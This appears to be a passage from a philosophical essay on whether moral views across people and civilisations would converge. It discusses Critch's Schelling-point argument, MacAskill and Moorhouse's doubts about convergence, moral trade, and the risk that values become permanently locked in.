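Vaniver suspects that the disagreement between Taoists and Confucians comes partly from preferences, though science may eventually show what human nature is like and bring all of one side over to the other. It would be astonishing if someone who valued self-expression above almost everything became a Confucian, or if someone who valued perfection that much became a Taoist of this kind. If a superintelligent Taoist and a superintelligent Confucian could each examine themselves and the world and decide not to change, there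 would be at least two endpoints.

Population ethics provides a clearer case. One person thinks that only reducing suffering matters, and concludes that a universe without life would be best. Another thinks that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows, and wants a great many happy people to exist. They could agree exactly about how much joy and pain a future would contain and still disagree about whether it should exist. A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, but she can't expect more accurate measurements of pain to reveal the mistake to either of them.

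One commenter thought that most moral progress is adaptation to material circumstances, and that we condemn slavery because we are now rich enough to do without it. Brown's point about Europe's rich slaveholding nations counts against this. Vaniver accepts that wealth explains some progress, but is more interested in changes to people's idea of what is good. He mainly uses "endpoint" to mean what people would choose once they had discovered every useful technology, when no further invention could make a new choice practical.

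Vaniver guesses that we are close to the dividing lines between endpoints. He suggests that American and Chinese society might lie in the same basin and Nazi society in a different one. If he is right, we are like the society at 40%, and a small effort to become wiser could make a permanent difference. But he gives no evidence for this guess, and evidence would be hard to get because we don't know where the lines are.

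### Rules that any civilisation would need

The most promising case for a single destination begins with cooperation. If pebble-sorters stole from each other, they would spend their days guarding pebbles instead of building heaps. They would do better with rules against theft and a habit of keeping promises, and so would we. Flight evolved independently in several groups of animals because it was useful to all of them. Civilisations that had never met might arrive at similar rules for the same reason.

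Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on artificial intelligence, develops this idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He begins with a kind of puzzle that the American economist Thomas Schelling made famous. You have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow, but you haven't chosen a place and you can't contact each other. You would probably go to the Eiffel Tower, because you would expect them to expect you to go there. If ten strangers were also trying to meet you, you would be even more confident that most of them would pick the tower.

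Critch then imagines asking beings from every possible kind of successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad. They can't communicate, and each is trying to give the answer that most of the others will give. His argument that they would say "bad" goes roughly like this:

1. Every civilisation has parts, such as people or groups, whose plans depend on keeping control of some resources.
2. If the civilisation encourages stealing, each part has to spend a lot on guarding what it has.
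3. So civilisations that discourage stealing tend to survive and grow. The same is true of groups of civilisations.
4. This argument is short, and the arguments for encouraging stealing are contrived.
5. So each being will expect the others to notice the short argument, and will say "bad".

In this conclusion, "stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against an action, so it might still be right to steal bread for a starving child. Critch claims only that all these beings could work out which answer to give, not that they all disapprove of stealing. A civilisation of thieves could work it out too, just as an atheist can predict what a room full of Christians will say about adultery.

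The answer depends on who is taking part. One reader reported that the answer to the question about Paris was the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the square in front of Notre-Dame when asked in French. Another reader imagined a civilisation in which one central mind starts and stops many assistants and takes back their resources whenever this is efficient. That civilisation might never need the idea of stealing. Critch doubted that the assistants would count as separate agents if the central mind intervened constantly, but this reply makes his conclusion depend on civilisations having fairly independent parts, as ours does.

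The selfish captain could accept all of this and ask why he should care what strangers across the universe would say. Critch grants that such norms don't force anyone to follow them, but he offers a practical reason to do so, which is that beings who follow them are easier to trust and will find more partners. But the runaway in the hold has little to offer as a partner, and the captain may find more partners among slaveholders by handing him over. For thousands of years, slave societies punished theft, kept contracts and traded with each other. Critch would say they recognised the right norm but applied it too narrowly. That may be true, but the benefits of cooperation didn't make them apply it more widely while the people they left out were too weak to punish them for it.

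Rules for cooperating also don't determine what goals the cooperation should serve. Humans and pebble-sorters could sign a treaty, keep it for a million years and fill their own parts of the galaxy with entirely different things. Some pairs of civilisations might never reach any moral agreement beyond such a treaty.

### Why we would share our science

We would expect to have more in common with the sorters in science. They would know that 1957 is 19 × 103, and their chemists, if they had any, would have found that hydrogen is the lightest element. They might use different units and have discovered things in a different order. But a civilisation that learns some science can build better instruments, which help it learn more. Civilisations that start in very different places would therefore plausibly end up with much the same physics.

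In the model, scientific truth has a large b. Conformity can keep a false theory popular for centuries, but badly designed bridges will still fall, and engineers who calculate the load correctly will eventually have more bridges standing. Some moral mistakes also cause practical problems. If nobody in a society keeps promises, its members will find it hard to trade or defend themselves, so they will have a reason to change whether or not they care about ethics.

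Other moral mistakes do little harm to the people who make them. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, this may be a moral catastrophe, but we don't suffer for it as we would for a mistake in building a bridge. Women and enslaved people helped to change how others treated them by protesting, striking and rebelling. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist unless we decide to create them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give these examples, add that we may one day design digital minds that enjoy serving us and never complain, even if there is something wrong with their servitude. If moral progress has depended on victims fighting back, we shouldn't expect it to continue where they can't.

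### Why present agreement may not last

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be motivated to bring one about. They assume, from an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Those futures may not be hard to reach if people aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers have built many because they were trying to. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what was good and then pursue it.

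MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a civilisation's morality has only one destination. They accept that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and freedom, but point out that these things are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose Ana thinks a good life is a pleasant one, and Ben thinks it is one in which people get what they want. Both will pay for hospitals, because illness is unpleasant and stops people from doing what they want. Once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape minds, Ana and Ben will have less to agree about. Ana may want to put people into a state of bliss in which they hardly want anything, and Ben may see little value in that.

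MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Hassan, think that pressure can produce agreement. In 1890, after the American government had pressed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, the church's president announced that God had told him to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, which is a further reason for caution. Two walkers who leave the same spot in directions that differ by one degree will be only 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture moral reflection as partly like a random walk, in which each person takes many steps in unpredictable directions. People who have taken only a few steps will still be close together, however far apart they end up.

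This picture doesn't show that people's moral views will drift apart, because it depends on the ground being roughly flat. In a deep valley, walkers who set off in different directions may all end up beside the same river. We don't yet know whether arguments or shared human feelings draw moral views together in a similar way, so how close those views are now is weak evidence of where they will end up.

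Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, that cause might disappear once AI did all the work. People with different moral views also disagree about how much progress there has been. Someone who thinks the world is better the more happy people it contains may regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people.

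AI might help people reflect, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it will eventually reason about ethics better than any human, but they doubt that most people would follow its advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. Similarly, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after a million years of reflection, you would no longer think their interests were more important than a stranger's.

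Wealth might make people more altruistic, because there is a limit to how much most of us want for ourselves. But some people might always want more, even if they already owned whole galaxies, and today's very rich people give away fairly little. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Patience might also favour altruists, since people who care about future generations save more and may come to own more of the world, although fanatics who are equally patient can save just as much.

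### Obstacles with and without moral facts

The main argument in the Forethought essay is that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, people have something to converge on, but independent moral facts needn't resemble anything people already want. The correct morality might strike nearly everyone as alien, so they might learn it and still not follow it.

How this would happen depends on whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Some philosophers think that anyone who believes an action is wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that the truth is demanding have a reason not to find out, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think that a person can believe an action is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, in which case whole societies could accept the moral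 truth and ignore it.

This is a good reason not to be confident that people would do what is right, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't. Quakers in Pennsylvania gave up slaves at some cost to themselves, and their children grew up thinking it was normal not to own them. A society that would reject an alien morality today might accept it over many generations if each had to take only a small step.

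If there are no independent moral facts, and what is good depends on what each of us would want after ideal reflection, then what is good is closer to what could motivate me, but there is less reason to expect you and me to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Carlsmith, doubt that an anti-realist can single out one correct way to reflect.

Reflection would also leave open what MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters, which are details that a moral theory needs but does not determine. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. To agree on the best future, they must also agree about what happiness is, what sort of brain or computer produces the most of it, and which experiences are best, including those no human has ever had. If no fact makes one experience better than another, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for the two utilitarians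 to pick the same one.

If there were ten such questions, each with five equally likely answers, and people answered them independently, two people would have about a one in ten million chance of agreeing on all ten. Real people wouldn't answer independently, because they have similar brains and read some of the same books. But those similarities would have to be very precise to make people agree about everything.

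This argument counts against Yudkowsky's view that nearly all humans share a standard and that pebble-sorters have a different one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely either that hardly anyone would converge, or that something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, would lead humans and aliens to the same view. Our common nature doesn't seem specific enough to pick out one kind of experience from trillions.

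How much this matters depends on what we want people to agree about. The two utilitarians may never agree about the best possible experience, but neither would want to enslave anyone. A civilisation's morality could have one destination on slavery and many on how to arrange a distant galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly concerned with the galaxies because they think most of the possible value is there. Someone who doubts that small differences between good futures matter so much can worry less about free parameters.

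Readers who accept the argument may be tempted to seek power, since nobody else will share their exact values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that one person could gain very little by doing so. Someone who began with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. But if people would converge in good conditions, the future could be very valuable, and a small improvement in everyone's chances would be worth more. They therefore recommend acting mainly as if convergence were possible. This advice about where effort would do the most good doesn't make convergence any more likely.

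### Trading instead of agreeing

People who will never agree can sometimes each get most of what they want. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a similar but much larger bargain, in which most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible. If the utilitarians got all the other galaxies we can reach, both groups could have nearly everything they wanted.

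Some goods can satisfy two views at once. A group that values only bliss and a group that values mainly wisdom could create people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes another kind of bargain, for people who share some values but not others. In its simplified example, each person gets a benefit of 1 by paying for something that only they value, but 1,000 if they all agree to pay for something that everyone values. This works only if their values partly overlap, because people with no shared values would have nothing to fund together, and people with identical values wouldn't need a deal.

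Similar moral views can be hard to reconcile. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have a lot in common, but no temple will please both, and each will want every galaxy. Either could more easily make a deal with someone who only wanted to preserve beautiful planets.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob can't bear cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what he owns. Bob then loses whether or not he gives in. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if suffering is worse than happiness is good. Trade depends on many people having something to trade. If a handful of people owned everything, those with the best values might not be among them. A majority could also ban what a minority valued most.

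MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now says 5% to 10%, partly because of the arguments for trade and convergence. Both figures are rough guesses, but they indicate how much of that value he thinks compromise might save.

Trade is less help to people who can't take part in it. Enslaved people had little to bargain with. A minority who cared about them could have paid the planters to free them, as the British Parliament eventually did, but only because that minority existed and had money and influence.

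### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a society's values can no longer change. Suppose a world government in 1750 had banned criticism of slavery, taught every child to approve of it and had some way to stay in power for ever. Nobody would have found out whether people would have rejected slavery after another thousand years of argument.

Permanent lock-in would be a disaster even if morality had only one destination, because the society would never reach it. If there are several destinations, even temporary lock-in can do permanent damage. In the earlier example, 40% of people hold value A. If a tyrant bans A's books and imprisons its leaders, the share might fall to 35% by the time the tyrant dies. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.05, A would then keep declining even though everyone was free to defend it again. If b were 0.25 instead, there would be no tipping point, and the tyrant would only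 have delayed A's victory.

If a civilisation's morality could have several destinations, it also matters more who is in charge when values become fixed, because they would be choosing between futures that might have little in common. If every careful thinker would reach the same view, a good person and a bad one might rule equally well in the end, provided both were willing to reflect and to act on their conclusions.

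Advanced AI could bring that decision closer. Vaniver expects a period in which groups with different philosophies compete, then a much more stable one in which views are more alike. One commenter replied that people will always find new things to want unless a single power takes control and fixes its values in place. MacAskill and Moorhouse say early lock-in could prevent a very good future even if people would otherwise have agreed about what was good. They also mention ideas so catchy that people can't give them up, which might fix a society's values without anyone planning it.

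*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on how to use advanced AI, recommends handing the future to a process that allows for moral growth and doesn't make our current mistakes permanent. This seems wise, since people in 1750 were sure of many things that we now reject. But such a process needs rules about whose views count and how to settle disagreements, and these rules could determine which morality a civilisation ends up with. For example, if plantation owners had designed the process in 1750, they would probably have excluded the people they enslaved.
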